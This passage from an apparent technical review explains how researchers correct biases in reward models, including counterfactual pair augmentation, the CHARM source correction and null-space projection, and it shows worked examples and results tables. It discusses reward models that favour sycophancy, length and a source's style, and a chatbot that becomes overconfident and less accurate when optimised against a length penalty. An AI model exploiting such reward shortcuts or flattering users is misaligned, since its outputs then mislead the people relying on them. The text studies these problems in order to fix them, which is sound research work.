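Bharadwaj and colleagues add new pairs that contradict the shortcut. They take pairs in which neither response has the unwanted feature and have GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They leave the chosen response unchanged and still label the altered one as rejected. They continue training the reward model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models.

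The features were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. After the extra training, the reward models' disagreement with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of the test pairs. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less, so training them against those features overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

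These tests also don't measure the effect of source, and the recipe could itself teach a reward model to use source as a shortcut. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response in every new pair, so the reward model could learn to give lower scores to anything that sounds like GPT-4o. The ordinary comparisons weaken that signal but don't remove it. A developer using the same idea to counter a source preference would need the source's style to appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses.

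#### Correcting the score of an overrated source

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, do test their correction on source. They found that several reward models gave some chatbots much higher scores than people's votes on Chatbot Arena would justify. The site turns those votes into an Elo rating for each chatbot, a system borrowed from chess. If O is the overrated chatbot and R a reference, the ratings imply that O should win with probability

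P = 1/(1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

A chatbot rated 100 points below the reference should win 36% of the time. The method adds a constant to all of O's scores to bring O's average predicted win rate to P. It then relabels the pairs using the adjusted scores and continues training the reward model on the relabeled pairs. If the constant is −1.5, a response by O that led by 2.0 still wins, but one that led by 1.0 now loses.

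In the main experiment, O was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small chatbot trained on preferences, and the reference was GPT-4o-mini. The mismatch in the table measures how far the reward model's win rate for O is from the win rate implied by people's votes, with 0 for a perfect match. The other columns give average accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | More training, labels uncorrected | More training, labels corrected |
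|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

Comparing the results with the uncorrected-labels column separates the effect of the correction from that of the extra training. On this comparison, Skywork gained 1.5 points and Mistral gained nothing. BTRM had little bias to correct and ended slightly below its starting score. The corrected Skywork model's win rates for two chatbots not used in the correction also moved closer to people's votes, so the correction probably did more than lower its scores for this Gemma model. Emojis were 2.38 times as common in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones before the labels were corrected, and 0.61 times as common afterward.

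This method has the advantage of keeping whatever part of a source's lead people agree with. But people may also vote for a style they like, and the correction would preserve that preference. Human writers have no Elo rating, so extending the method to them would require separate blind comparisons between human and generated responses.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues change a reward model without retraining it. Just before it gives a score, the model represents the conversation and response as a list of numbers, v. To find the direction in these numbers that corresponds to a feature, the researchers average v over examples with the feature and over examples without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. If p is that direction, they replace v with

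v′ = v − (p·v)p

which leaves v′ with no component along p. This is *null-space projection*.

Suppose v has only two numbers. The first measures how much a response sounds like source A, the second measures its quality, and the score is their sum.

| Response | v | Original score | Score after removing p = (1, 0) | Score after removing p = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response by A | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | −0.08 |
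| Good response by A | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Good response by B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |

The original model scores A's weak response above B's good one. If the measured direction is purely style, (1, 0), the projection corrects this and scores the two good responses equally. But if A's examples were also better on average, the measured direction would mix style and quality, as in (0.8, 0.6), and the projection would also remove most of quality's effect on the score. A's good response would score only 0.16 above A's weak one, instead of 1, and B's good response would score above A's equally good one.

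The direction for length came from short and wordy versions of correct maths answers. Removing it reduced the correlation between length and reward in the older DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, which has much more varied material. Removing a direction for expressions of uncertainty reduced the penalty that all five reward models gave answers for opening with "I'm not entirely sure".

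Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the uncertainty correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that neither correction does significant harm, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on that benchmark.

They class model style, along with sycophancy, as resistant to this kind of correction. For sycophancy, they found that a projection couldn't reduce a reward model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing its agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. For model style, they argue that no single direction can capture the signal because it is mixed with content and varies with the prompt. Their main results for style are correlations, which fit that explanation but don't test it.

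### When a correction moves the problem

A correction that works on a test set can still fail when a chatbot is trained on the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with reinforcement learning, using a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token as the reward. As they increased the penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot also became more confident, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One possible reason is that hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages.

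The same could happen with source. A reward model that no longer favours GPT-4o's phrasing might put more weight on length or confidence, which often accompany that phrasing.

A fixed test set can't show whether a correction succeeded, shifted the bias elsewhere or destroyed useful information. Lamparth and colleagues prove that all three outcomes can produce identical results on the test data, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on which responses the chatbot produces during training, and the test set may not contain them. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

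They recommend using the corrected reward either to pick the best of several answers or in a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two different starting chatbots. The developer should then check the quality of the answers and measure any change in length, confidence and sycophancy. When they tested the projection method by picking the best of several answers, it still improved results for four of the five reward models. For a source correction, it would also make sense to repeat the audit on the new answers.

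### Whether source information is worth keeping

The main objection to all these remedies is that the source may carry real information about quality. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took every rejected response from the small model s1-3B and drew the chosen responses from increasingly capable models. A language model rated how well each reasoning step followed from the last on a five-point scale. Chosen responses scored an average of 0.96 points higher than rejected ones when they came from s1-7B, and 2.0 points higher when they came from s1-32B. Chatbots trained on pairs whose sources differed more in ability also did better on science and coding questions, though hardly any better on maths. Balancing the sources would have removed much of this information about quality.

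In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it could already write. Training on a difference can also teach pure formatting. In one of their demonstrations, the responses differed in their number of bold sections, and the trained model began writing more bold sections.

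Curci and colleagues' results partly answer the objection. Their larger generators wrote the better responses, yet a fixed pair of sources still gave little or no average improvement. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who trained on long mathematical reasoning. A stronger model's advantage may be large enough there to outweigh the effect of its style, while the OLMo dataset covers more varied requests. But a stronger model's style may also differ more from s1-3B's, and Lee and colleagues didn't vary style and quality separately.

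In another experiment, they had a single model write both responses and labelled the pairs in every combination of correct and incorrect answers. All four versions raised the trained chatbot's maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one in which the incorrect answer was labelled as chosen. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the labels conveyed which answer was better.

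Whether to keep the source preference depends on how the developer will use the reward model. In the invented audit, removing it would leave accuracy at about 81% on pairs whose responses come from different sources. Keeping it gives higher accuracy if the better response comes from the preferred source in more than about 64% of those pairs. If that happens in 80% of them, removing the preference lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. A developer who only wants to rank existing responses from the same sources might reasonably keep it.

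In reinforcement learning, the answers being compared all come from one chatbot, so a correction should preserve the 74% for pairs with a constant source. If the audit after a correction gave 81% for agreement, 80% for conflict and 74% for a constant source, the source preference would be nearly gone and the model would still rank answers from one source as well as before. Results of 72%, 71% and 65% would show an equally small source preference, but the correction would also have removed information about quality.
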